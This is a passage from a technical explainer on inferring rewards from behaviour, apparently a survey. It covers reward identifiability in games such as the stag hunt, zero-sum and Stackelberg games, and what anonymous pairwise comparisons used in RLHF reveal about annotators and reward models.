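| Anna hunts hare, Ben stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria without randomizing | both stag; both hare | both stag | both stag; one stag and one hare |

In the true game, Anna and Ben could get stuck hunting hare, because neither would gain by switching alone. That can't happen in the game where stag is always better. In the game with the disaster, they have a reason to choose different animals, which they never have in the true game.

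A single agent's optimal policies all earn the same total reward, so it doesn't matter which one the agent follows, but equilibria of a game can have very different values, such as 3 and 1 for each hunter here. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore judge an inferred game by its *Nash gap*, the most that any player could gain, under the true rewards, by abandoning the equilibrium computed from the inferred rewards. Suppose an engineer programs two robots with the rewards from the disaster game, and one settles on hunting stag and the other on hunting hare. In the true game both catch nothing, and the hare hunter would gain 3 by switching to stag, so the Nash gap is 3.

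An observer who had also seen Anna and Ben hunt hare together as an equilibrium could have ruled out both misleading games. Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only rewards consistent with every equilibrium of the true game. But a pair that has settled on stag never shows the observer the other equilibria, and computing even one equilibrium of a general Markov game is intractable.

### What randomness adds

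Players who sometimes choose worse actions reveal more. In an *entropy-regularized* game, each player maximizes expected reward plus λ times the entropy of their own choice, where entropy measures unpredictability and is highest when all actions are equally likely. If the game has one state and the opponent plays action b with probability ν(b), the player's best response is a logit choice rule. The probability of action a is proportional to

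exp(Σ ν(b) R(a, b) / λ),

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions and R(a, b) is the player's reward. When both players respond to each other in this way, they are in the logit version of quantal response equilibrium. (Without the logit formula, as the previous section explained, noisy play can be consistent with any payoffs.)

If μ(a) is the observed probability of action a, the rule implies that for any two actions a and a′,

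λ ln[μ(a) / μ(a′)] = Σ ν(b) [R(a, b) − R(a′, b)].

The player's choices therefore reveal only how much better one action is than another on average against the opponent's current strategy, not how much better it is against each of the opponent's actions.

Suppose Anna chooses between the library and the pool on Saturdays, with λ = 1, and Ben tosses a coin to decide where he goes. She may enjoy his company, not care about it, or want to avoid him:

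| Anna's attitude | Library's advantage if Ben is there | Library's advantage if Ben is at the pool | Anna's library visits if Ben tosses a coin | Anna's library visits if Ben always goes there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys his company | 1 | −1 | 50% | 73% |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Avoids him | −1 | 1 | 50% | 27% |

While Ben tosses a coin, the observer can't tell the three attitudes apart. Recording where both of them go each week doesn't help, because they choose simultaneously and their choices are unrelated. The observer can learn which attitude Anna has only if Ben changes his strategy.

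With several states, Anna's choices also depend on where each action may lead. The ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found for a single agent then comes on top of the one about Ben. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the data determine only

Σ ν(b|s) R(s, a, b) = λ ln μ(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state),

where γ is the weight on the next period and V can be any function of the state. The formula is the same as for one agent, except that an average over Ben's actions has replaced Anna's reward.

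Regularization does help in the stag hunt if the observer knows that the game treats both hunters alike. Suppose λ is 2 for Anna and 1 for Ben, and they hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. Let x be the advantage of stag when the other person hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare when the other person hunts hare. Then

0.89x − 0.11y = 2 ln(0.78/0.22)

0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11).

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, as in the true game. (The paper gives Anna's λ as 0.5, but its probabilities require 2.) The equations have a unique solution only because the hunters differ in how randomly they choose. If both had the same λ and hunted stag equally often, the two equations would be identical. If the hunters' payoffs could differ, there would be four unknown advantages and still only two equations.

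Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on regularization to leave the game with a single equilibrium. But in games like this one, it does so only if it adds enough randomness. If λ is 0.25 for both hunters, the game has one equilibrium in which each hunts stag about 3% of the time and another in which each nearly always does.

### When one player's gain is the other's loss

A *zero-sum game* has only one equilibrium under entropy regularization. Each player's payoffs are the negative of the other's, so there are fewer unknowns, and both players' choices provide evidence about the same payoffs. If one player has m actions and the other n, their choice probabilities give (m − 1) + (n − 1) equations. With ten actions each, there are 18 equations for 100 unknown payoffs.

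In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the value of a target and whether anyone is guarding it. They prove that the data determine the weights uniquely if and only if d of the equations are independent, meaning that the coefficient matrix has rank d. This is impossible if d is greater than m + n − 2.

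Rewards can't always be identified, even when they depend on only a few features. Suppose Anna wins a stake from Ben if they go to the same place and loses it to him if they don't. The stake is the only unknown in two equations, but both players go to each place half the time whatever the stake is. Both equations therefore reduce to 0 = 0, and an observer can't infer the stake.

When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of weights that fit the data and fall within a size limit. The estimated set approaches the true one at the usual rate as the sample grows. They extend the method to Markov games in which rewards and transitions both depend on known features.

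Another way to reduce the unknowns is to assume that rewards are *separable*, meaning that each is the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. In the Saturday example, Ben's choice would then add the same amount to all of Anna's options, so it cancels out when she compares them. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in zero-sum games, separability makes rewards identifiable up to a constant. The assumption is drastic, though. In a game with one state, it means that Anna's best choice never depends on what Ben does, which removes the strategic interaction the observer wanted to study.

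### Careful players and careless ones

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows λ, which measures how random the players' choices are. If λ is unknown, the observer can't distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless player with a lot at stake. For example, a player chooses the library 73% of the time if its advantage is 1 and λ = 1, but also if its advantage is 10 and λ = 10.

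*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this problem in zero-sum games whose two players share the same unknown λ. Multiplying λ and all the feature weights by the same number leaves behavior unchanged, so the paper fixes the scale by requiring the squared weights to sum to one. With the scale fixed, the data determine both λ and the weights if and only if the rank condition holds and at least one player favors some actions over others. If both players choose all their actions equally often, the rewards could be tiny or the players could be extremely careless.

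Fixing the size of the weights is only a choice of units. When Virk and colleagues deliberately assumed a size between a tenth and ten times the true one, their estimate of λ was wrong by the same factor, but their estimates of the features' relative importance remained accurate. Anna's choices depend only on the ratio of rewards to λ, so relative importance is enough to predict how she would respond to a new strategy of Ben's if she stays as careful as before. We still can't tell from it whether she cares more about the outcome than someone else does.

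A payment can supply a more meaningful unit. If offering Anna $5 to go to the library triples her odds of going, then λ is worth $5/ln 3, or about $4.55, and the observer can express her other rewards in dollars.

### Estimating the set or choosing one member

Real observers have to estimate the players' strategies from a limited number of actions. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) study how many observations it takes to locate the feasible set in games with one state and no entropy regularization. If the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium, no fixed number of observations is enough in every case.

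To see why, suppose Ben always goes to the library. If Anna never goes to the pool, the library must be at least as good for her, and it may be much better. If she goes to the pool once in a million Saturdays, the two must be equally good, because in an exact equilibrium nobody chooses a worse option. A record of 1,000 Saturdays will almost certainly look the same in both cases, yet the sets of payoffs that fit the two cases are very different.

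The problem becomes solvable if the observer knows that players choose each action either never or with at least some probability p. Suppose each player has n actions, and the observer wants to locate the set to within ε with a chance of failure of at most δ. Barbara and colleagues show that the required number of observations is then roughly proportional to

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)) + (n + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

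The first term is the number of observations needed to see the rarest action at least once. For a 95% chance of seeing an action that a player takes 1% of the time, it is about 300. The second term is the number needed to estimate the probabilities precisely, and halving ε quadruples it.

Players in an *approximate* equilibrium may give up as much as α by not choosing their best response. A rare visit to the pool therefore doesn't imply that the pool is exactly as good as the library, so the observer doesn't need to know p. For small ε, the required number of observations is proportional to (n + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²α), which grows without limit as α approaches zero. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than constant or logarithmic factors. They also show that a simple method achieves them. It treats the observed frequencies as the players' strategies and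 keeps every payoff matrix for which those strategies would be an equilibrium.

More data doesn't reduce this set to a single game, and adding players makes the set harder to estimate. Freihaut and Ramponi's bounds for Markov games grow with the number of combinations of the players' actions, and ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations in every state.

Many earlier algorithms return a single reward function for each player. In 2021, Justin Fu, Tacchetti, Perolat and Bachrach split the problem into one single-agent problem per player, but observed that rewards learned naively in this way tend to lack insightful structure. MA-AIRL, which Yu, Song and Ermon introduced in 2019, assumes a noisy equilibrium based on logit responses and searches for rewards under which the recorded behavior is likely. If several rewards fit the data equally well, the assumptions and the training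 procedure determine which one is returned. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for studying social behavior, looks for representative rewards that make the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, and doesn't claim to recover the true ones.

### Learning by probing

Sometimes the observer is also a player. Suppose Ben wants Anna to be at the library, wherever he is himself. So far he has always tossed a coin to decide where to go, and she has gone to the library half the time. He should always go to the library if she enjoys his company, and always go to the pool if she avoids him. She will be at the library 73% of the time if he chooses correctly, and 27% if he doesn't. He can't work out which place to choose from the coin-toss Saturdays, however many he has recorded.

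In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove that this can happen with any fixed strategy. They study a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds to it. The follower chooses by a logit rule with a known λ. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's exact rewards, only enough about them to choose a nearly optimal strategy. Bergerault and colleagues call this *strategic identifiability*.

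In their proof, each player has two actions, and the leader wants the follower to take one of them. For any fixed leader strategy, they construct two possible followers who both choose 50/50 against it but respond in opposite ways when it changes. For example, if Ben goes to the library 80% of the time, the library's advantage for Anna could be 0.2 when he is there and −0.8 when he isn't, or −0.2 and 0.8. Weighted by how often Ben is there, both pairs average to zero. No method that only observes responses to the fixed strategy can guarantee a small loss for both followers with a probability above one half, even with unlimited data.

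Ben can solve his problem by going to the library on each of the next 25 Saturdays. If Anna enjoys his company, there is a 99% chance she will be there on most of them. If she avoids him, the chance is below 1%.

With many actions and features, it is harder to see which strategies would be informative. The algorithm by Bergerault and colleagues starts with a warm-up phase that tries a range of strategies. After that, it repeatedly estimates the follower's feature weights and chooses the strategy whose response should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. After K responses, the leader's loss from not knowing the true weights is at most about proportional to d/√K, where d is the number of features. In the hardest games, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least

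(R/44) × √(d/K)

for some follower, where R is the largest reward the leader can receive. (This holds when d is at least 32 and K is at least 4d.) Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm's loss therefore falls as fast with additional data as that of any method could.

The upper bound requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with the size of the follower's rewards relative to λ, because a follower who almost never takes a worse action reveals little about how much worse it is. In practice, the algorithm seems to need a much shorter warm-up. In a simulated anti-poaching task, using 50 warm-up responses instead of none made little difference.

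This task uses a model of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers choose how often to follow each of 23 patrol routes, and a poacher chooses among 23 places. The poacher's reward depends on the value of the animals at the chosen place, how much the patrols cover it, and the product of the two. The algorithm has to learn the weights of these three features from at most 1,600 poacher actions.

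Bergerault and colleagues compared probing with methods that chose patrols at random and methods that observed a fixed strategy that was already an equilibrium or optimal for the rangers' original goal. For that goal, probing did about as well as the best of the other methods or better. Its advantage was clearer when the rangers' priorities changed and they had to plan new patrols using the weights already learned. But with 23 places and only three weights, even a fixed patrol strategy can satisfy the rank condition, so the experiment mainly shows that probing can learn faster, while the proof shows that it is sometimes necessary. In another simulation, only one of the leader's actions affected the follower's reward, and probing's advantage grew with the number of uninformative actions.

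The simulated poachers behaved as the algorithm assumes. They also reacted only to the current patrol strategy, whereas a real poacher who noticed that the rangers were experimenting might try to mislead them.

### Agents that are still learning

An outsider who can't take part in the game can't probe the players. But if the players are still learning, their strategies change on their own. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) use these changes to infer the rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, such as a platform's secret bonus scheme.

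They prove that if an agent responds to each observed action of the others according to a logit rule with a known λ, its choices identify the payoff differences between its own actions, given what the others did. In the Saturday example, Anna would find out where Ben was before choosing. She would go to the library 73% of the time when he was there and 27% when he was at the pool, which would show that she enjoys his company. An outsider could learn this even though Ben was tossing a coin.

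The method assumes that each agent keeps a score for every action. After each round, the agent updates the scores using what each action would have earned, given what the others did. For any candidate payoff rule, a computer can calculate the scores and the probability of the recorded actions. The method then adjusts the rule to make that probability as high as possible.

In simulations with four agents and five actions, An and Du's method recovered payoff differences more accurately than one that estimated a separate payoff for every combination of actions. But this accuracy depended on describing the learning process correctly. When they assumed the wrong amount of randomness, they predicted the agents' behavior under new conditions poorly. The agents also have to try enough combinations of actions, because payoffs can't be inferred from behavior in situations that never arise.

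### Very large populations

With hundreds of agents, there are too many possible combinations of actions to enumerate. A *mean-field game* avoids this problem by assuming that the population is so large that no single agent noticeably affects it, and that each agent responds only to the distribution of everyone's states and actions. An observer can then analyze each agent as if it were alone in a fixed environment. But observing a population that has settled into equilibrium shows only how agents respond to that one distribution.

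Suppose 60% of a city's commuters drive and the rest take the train, and they follow a logit rule with λ = 1. The utility advantage of driving must then be about 0.4. It may be 0.4 however many people drive, or it may be 3.4 − 5x, where x is the share who drive, because traffic makes driving less attractive. Both explanations fit the data. If the city introduces a toll that lowers each driver's utility by one unit, the share who drive will fall to 35% under the first explanation but only to 49% under the second, because lighter traffic will attract some drivers back. To tell them apart beforehand, the observer would need to see how people respond when traffic differs for other reasons, such as a rail strike that forces some commuters to drive.

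An and Du tested their method on groups of 40 to 300 simulated agents, each with 10 to 40 actions. As in a mean-field game, an agent's payoff depended only on its own action and on how many agents took each action. These counts changed over time because the agents were learning. Errors in the estimated payoff differences stayed very small at every population size. But predictions of how the whole group would behave after a change in how the agents learned became less accurate as the population grew.

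## What anonymous comparisons reveal about the people who made them

People who compare the answers of AI systems usually don't see what other people chose, so they have little chance to influence or outguess each other. The difficulty is again that the records mix people with different tastes. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe the usual data for training language models on human preferences. A model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers collect these labels from many annotators and typically fit a logit rule to all of them, as if one person had made every choice. Labels pooled without a record of who made each choice are *anonymous comparisons*. They reveal only limited information about the annotators, whatever training method developers use.

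### Opposite tastes that cancel out

Suppose annotators follow the mixed logit, so their rewards are weighted sums of features such as length and politeness. If β lists an annotator's weights and d lists the differences between the features of two answers, the logit rule gives

P(first answer) = σ(β · d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population in which half the annotators have weights β and the other half have weights −β. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the share who choose the first answer is

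½σ(β · d) + ½σ(−β · d) = ½

for every pair of answers, whatever β is. For example, half the annotators may like long answers and half may like short ones. The labels split evenly whether these annotators follow their taste 60% or 99% of the time. They would also split evenly if the disagreement were about politeness, or if nobody cared about either feature. The preference distribution is therefore not identified, even with infinitely many annotators.

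Opposite tastes also partly cancel out when the two groups differ in size. If 60% of annotators have weights β and 40% have −β, the labels have the same distribution as if 20% had weights β and 80% were indifferent. If those weights are on length, a developer could conclude that most annotators don't care about length when all of them do.

The cancellation depends on even starting odds. Suppose every annotator began with odds of 3 to 1 against the first answer, a 25% chance of choosing it. A change to that answer then tripled the odds of choosing it for half the annotators and divided them by three for the rest. The two halves would now choose it 50% and 10% of the time. The average would rise from 25% to 30%, so the disagreement would show. Everyone in the evening-hours example started at even odds, but annotators comparing two answers from the same model generally don't.

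### One choice among three answers

Now suppose annotators choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, with equal steps in length. In the second and third populations below, half the annotators like length and half dislike it. For those who like length, each step multiplies the odds of choosing the longer answer over the shorter one by 2.7 if the taste is mild and by 7.4 if it is strong. For those who dislike it, each step divides the odds by the same amounts.

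| Population | Short | Medium | Long | Any two of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50–50 |
| Mild opposite tastes | 38% | 24% | 38% | 50–50 |
| Strong opposite tastes | 44% | 12% | 44% | 50–50 |

Fewer people pick the medium answer as tastes become stronger, because it is nobody's favorite. A person who picks the long answer has chosen it over both of the others, so a single label gives information about two comparisons by the same person, which a pairwise label never does.

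Chidambaram and colleagues point out that Fox and colleagues' mixed logit theorem applies when there are at least three answers to choose from. Under the theorem's conditions, one choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights. One condition is that weights are independent of features, which here means that annotators' weights must be unrelated to the prompts and answers they see. Assigning prompts at random can ensure this, but the condition would probably fail if annotators wrote their own prompts.

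The result also requires linear rewards and logit noise. Without such assumptions, three-way choices may not be enough. Fishburn's two populations, for example, make the same choices from every menu, including every menu of three. Chidambaram and colleagues leave the case of more general rewards open.

They tested the idea on simulated annotators who chose among phrases from a personality dataset. Two of the three simulated personalities had exactly opposite weights and made up 30% of annotators each. Every annotator made only one choice, from either two phrases or three. An algorithm then alternated between estimating each annotator's type and training one language model per type. For each personality, the table shows how accurately the best resulting model predicted its preferences:

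| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but slightly reduced it for the third. Accuracy also remained well below that of models trained with known personalities, so the types were not easy to learn even though they were identifiable.

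Another solution is to link many comparisons to the same annotator. If we know how often someone prefers the first answer in a pair, the log odds give one linear equation for that person's weights. Finding the weights for ten features therefore requires at least ten sufficiently different pairs, and realistic reward models have far more features.

### Three explanations of an even split

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask what comparisons reveal if we don't assume logit noise or linear rewards. They consider one pair of answers at a time. On any occasion, a person may prefer the first answer (+1), prefer the second (−1) or have no preference (0). The last category includes ties, refusals and cases where the person can't compare the answers. If the form requires a choice, a person with no preference picks each answer with probability 1/2.

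Let m be a person's average response, which is their chance of preferring the first answer minus their chance of preferring the second. Three quantities then describe the population:

- μ is the average of m, and measures the overall direction of preference.
- τ is the variance of m between people, and measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of responses that express no preference.

The share of labels for the first answer is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous comparisons identify μ. But an even split, with μ = 0, has at least three possible explanations:

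| | τ | α | One person asked twice gives different answers | Would decline to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer each answer | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A developer might want to average out the disagreement in the first case, give different people different answers in the second, and ask a better question in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based only on anonymous labels can reliably tell such cases apart.

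They also work out exactly which values of τ and α fit a given μ. These are all the nonnegative values for which

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If someone has no preference a fraction a of the time, their m must lie between −(1 − a) and 1 − a. Since the size of m is never larger than 1, m² can't exceed 1 − a either. Averaging these two limits over the population gives the two inequalities.

Suppose 70% of labels favor the first answer, so μ = 0.4. Everyone may choose it 70% of the time, which makes both τ and α zero. Or 70% of people may always prefer it and 30% always prefer the other, which makes τ 0.84. Or 40% may always prefer it while the other 60% have no preference and choose each answer half the time, which makes α 0.6 and τ 0.24. The labels determine τ and α only if they are unanimous.

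### Asking the same person twice

Suppose two different annotators disagree about a pair of answers 50% of the time, but one annotator who sees the pair twice gives different answers only 20% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that

disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = τ/2.

The difference is 0.3, and τ is twice that, or 0.6. To derive this, write each label as +1 or −1. Two labels disagree with probability (1 − their average product)/2. The average product is μ² for labels from two different people, and μ² + τ for two labels from the same person.

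We still can't infer the distribution of preferences from τ. In one population with these figures, everyone has a favorite and chooses it 89% of the time, with half favoring each answer. In another, 60% of people always give the same answer, again with half on each side, and the other 40% choose at random. Asking each person four times could distinguish the two populations, because all four answers would agree 62% of the time in the first and 65% in the second. With only two answers per person, α could also be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, since people who choose at random may or may not have a preference at the time.

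The formula assumes that a person's tendencies stay the same and that the two answers are otherwise independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it. If everyone chose at random the first time, and half repeated that answer from memory while the rest chose at random again, they would contradict themselves 25% of the time, and the formula would give a τ of 0.5 instead of zero. Waiting longer before the second question gives people time to forget, but also to change their minds. If the population is completely divided and 10% of people switch sides between the two questions, the formula gives 0.8 instead of 1.

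Even a correct τ doesn't show that people have different values. As Saravanan and colleagues note, annotators may disagree consistently because they interpret the task differently.

### Letting people decline to choose

If annotators can choose "neither", the share who choose it is α. The difference between the shares choosing the first and second answers is still μ, but τ is still unknown. For example, if 35% choose each answer and 30% choose "neither", τ can be anything from 0 to 0.7. To identify all three quantities, we need both repeated questions and a "neither" option.

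A single "neither" button also doesn't separate people who find the answers equally good from people who can't compare them. The first group might accept either answer, while the second might need more information. Saravanan and colleagues show that a separate button for each reason identifies the share of people in each group, if people use the buttons as intended.

Without a "no preference" button, we can't tell which answer more people prefer unless those with no preference pick each answer equally often. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer answer B, nobody prefers answer A, and the remaining 60% don't care but always pick A because it is longer. A then wins 60% of the labels, although everyone with a preference prefers B. Showing the answers in random order would cancel out a habit of picking whichever comes first, but not a habit of picking the longer one. Even over repeated questions,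 someone who always breaks ties by length would look like someone with a lasting preference for longer answers.

### Why the average reward is hard to learn

A developer may want to know only which answer has the higher average reward. Suppose three quarters of annotators prefer A by about 0.7 units of reward and choose it two times out of three. The remaining quarter prefer B by 10 units and almost always choose it. The labels split 50–50, but the average reward is about 2 units higher for B. If we swap A and B, the average reward is about 2 units higher for A, and the labels still split 50–50. Comparisons of these two answers therefore do not identify which one has the higher average reward.

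Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that the problem is general. If we multiply everyone's rewards in any population by 100, then add indifferent people until the original members make up 1% of the total, the average rewards stay the same. But 99% of the annotators now choose at random, so every comparison splits somewhere between 49.5% and 50.5%. We can bring the labels as close to random as we like by using a larger multiplier and adding more indifferent people to match.

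Suppose an algorithm could rank three answers by average reward more accurately than guessing, using a number of comparisons that depends only on the average rewards. It would have to succeed however large the multiplier was, and so also on pure coin tosses. But the coin tosses are the same whichever of the six possible rankings is right, and the algorithm can't return each ranking more than a sixth of the time, so no such algorithm exists. The proof applies to any choice rule under which small changes in reward have small effects on choice probabilities, including the logit rule.

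If rewards are linear and the features of answers can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, the average weights are identifiable in principle. As with small changes in evening hours, the response to a tiny difference depends on the average weights, so unlimited comparisons would reveal them, though not the rest of the distribution. Suppose the answers A and B above differ in a single feature. If that difference were a hundred times smaller, B would win 50.5% of the labels, and it would take tens of thousands of comparisons to be confident that this wasn't chance. People with stronger preferences would require smaller differences and more comparisons, so no fixed number is enough for every population. Few pairs of written answers differ so slightly and in only one respect.

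More information about the annotators can help. Suppose they belong to known types, and one person of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues use the pairs on which all types agree. If one type prefers A by 3 units and another prefers B by 1, both choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. When they agree, the odds that they chose A are therefore 7.4 to 1. The natural logarithm of these odds is 2, the sum of the two utility differences (3 and −1), so the average difference is 1.

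This method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a broad class of methods that train a language model directly on the labels must also discard these pairs to find the best model for the average reward. Developers can use these pairs by learning a separate reward function for each type and averaging them, but this takes more training and still requires knowing each annotator's type.

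### What response times add

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the time each choice takes can make the average preference identifiable, even from one anonymous choice per person. They use the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model in psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and chooses the first when the evidence reaches b or the second when it reaches −b. The utility difference v determines how fast the evidence tends to move toward the preferred option, so people with strong preferences usually decide sooner. The chance of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), a logit rule.

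In the previous example, the annotators who mildly prefer A would take nearly five times as long on average as those who strongly prefer B. Choices of B would therefore be about 40% quicker than choices of A. If we swapped A and B, choices of A would be quicker, so response times would distinguish the two populations that the labels could not.

To estimate the average utility difference, Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that is larger for quick choices. They choose the weight so that each person's expected result is exactly that person's v. Averaging over many people gives the average v without knowing who made which choice. The weight depends on b, which they estimate from how rare very quick choices are. For comparisons among many different answers, they also assume that rewards are linear.

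The method requires everyone to have the same boundary. Otherwise, a quick choice might come from an impatient person with no strong preference. If boundaries differ, the estimate of b approaches the lowest boundary in the population, and one choice per person isn't enough to correct the error. The common boundary also provides the scale for comparing people's utilities. It implies that if two people choose equally quickly and consistently, they care equally about the outcome, but their choices and response times can't confirm this.

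Reading time is another difficulty. Echenique and colleagues can estimate and subtract it if it is the same for every choice, but they leave random or individual differences in reading time for future work. With long answers, these differences could easily be larger than the differences in decision time.

Researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices in which 98 people could take a smaller amount of money today or $10 later. They wanted to estimate the relative weights that the average person puts on money and delay. As a benchmark, they analyzed each person's choices separately and averaged the results. They then estimated the average weights from anonymous samples of the same data. With 5,000 choices, the estimated direction of the weights was within 4 degrees of the benchmark when they used response times, and between 6 and 7 degrees away with the usual method, which uses choices alone.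 The usual method was therefore already close in this case. Standard datasets for training language models don't include response times, but websites that collect comparisons could easily record them.

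## What one reward model learned from many people represents

Anonymous comparisons can be explained in many ways, but developers usually fit one reward function to all the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the standard procedure. Developers replace the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust this *reward model* until its numbers make the recorded choices as likely as possible under a logit rule, and train a chatbot to give answers with high rewards. If everyone had the same preferences and followed the logit rule, the numbers would approach their shared utilities, up to a constant. When people disagree, training still produces a number for every answer, but what the numbers measure is less obvious.

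### Counting wins

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model's scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer. The name comes from a voting rule associated with the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, which gives candidates more points the higher each voter ranks them.

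Suppose a chatbot can reply to a question with a joke, an explanation or a link, and people always choose the reply they like better:

| Share of people | Joke | Explanation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

The joke has the highest average utility and beats each of the other replies 60% of the time. The explanation beats the joke 40% of the time and the link 90% of the time, so it wins 65% of its comparisons on average. The reward model therefore gives the highest score to the explanation instead of the joke.

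The theorem follows from the condition for the best fit. Let r(a) be the score of answer a, and σ the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the model predicts fewer wins for an answer than it actually has, raising its score improves the fit, and if it predicts more, lowering the score does. At the best fit, therefore,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a beats c)

for every answer a, where both sums run over the other answers c. If we also count half a win for each answer against itself, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer. An answer with more actual wins must then have a higher score.

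The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each answer any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that when some answers appear more often than others, the same argument works with a weighted Borda count, which is an answer's chance of beating another drawn at random from those that annotators see.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

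No set of scores fits the choices in this example exactly. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the odds that the joke beats the link must equal the odds that the joke beats the explanation times the odds that the explanation beats the link. Here the product is 1.5 × 9, or 13.5 to 1, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what training does in such cases. Of all the comparison probabilities that a Bradley-Terry model can produce, it finds those closest to the observed ones. It measures closeness by the *KL divergence*, which says how badly one set of probabilities predicts data generated by another, and averages this over pairs according to how often annotators compare them. Mathematicians call this a projection, as when one finds the point on a line nearest to a point outside it.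 With equally common pairs, the result is:

| Comparison | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Joke beats explanation | 60% | 46% |
| Joke beats link | 60% | 74% |
| Explanation beats link | 90% | 76% |

The model predicts the wrong win rate for every pair, and it picks the wrong winner between the joke and the explanation. But it correctly predicts that the joke wins 60% of its comparisons overall and the explanation 65%, as the fitting condition requires. If annotators compared the joke with the explanation twice as often as the other pairs, the model would fit that pair better and the joke would get the highest score, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

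Pukdee and colleagues also show when a Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. It does so, for example, if the winning and losing answers to each prompt come from separate, independent sources, as when a developer uses one system to write good examples and another to write bad ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. A model can therefore fit such data perfectly by measuring how the two systems differ, without measuring what people want.

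### Summaries and electric cars

Counting wins can favor a compromise that is nobody's strong preference. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups who rate summaries of three lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

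Short and long summaries have the same average reward, and medium ones have a lower average. But if people follow the logit rule, medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, so it has the highest Borda count. The margin is tiny because the people who dislike medium summaries reject them more consistently than the others choose them. If everyone chose more carefully, as if all the rewards were doubled, medium would win 59% of its comparisons. If everyone chose less carefully, as if the rewards were halved, it would win less than 48% and come last. The ranking by average reward would be the same in all three cases.

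In another example by Shirali and colleagues, one group gives answers A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and a second group of the same size gives them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average reward and barely beats A in direct comparisons. But A beats C 57% of the time, while B beats C only 52% of the time. Raising C's share of the answers that annotators see from 2% to 4% is enough to put A ahead of B in the learned rewards.

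Shirali and colleagues tested whether this matters with real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle as their next purchase. The four options ran from very likely to not at all likely. They divided the respondents into Republicans, Democrats and others, and used a logit rule to infer each group's rewards from its answers. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The Borda count with evenly sampled alternatives put the third option first, though each group ranked it second or third. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between alternatives changed the winner again.

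The respondents were describing their own plans and never compared the options in pairs. The average rewards are also estimates, which rely on the logit rule and treat everyone in a political group as alike. The example was also not typical. Among 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, a different choice of alternatives could change the ranking for 306 and the winner for 136, or 9%. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the probability was enough to change the ranking.

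### Is this a good way to count votes?

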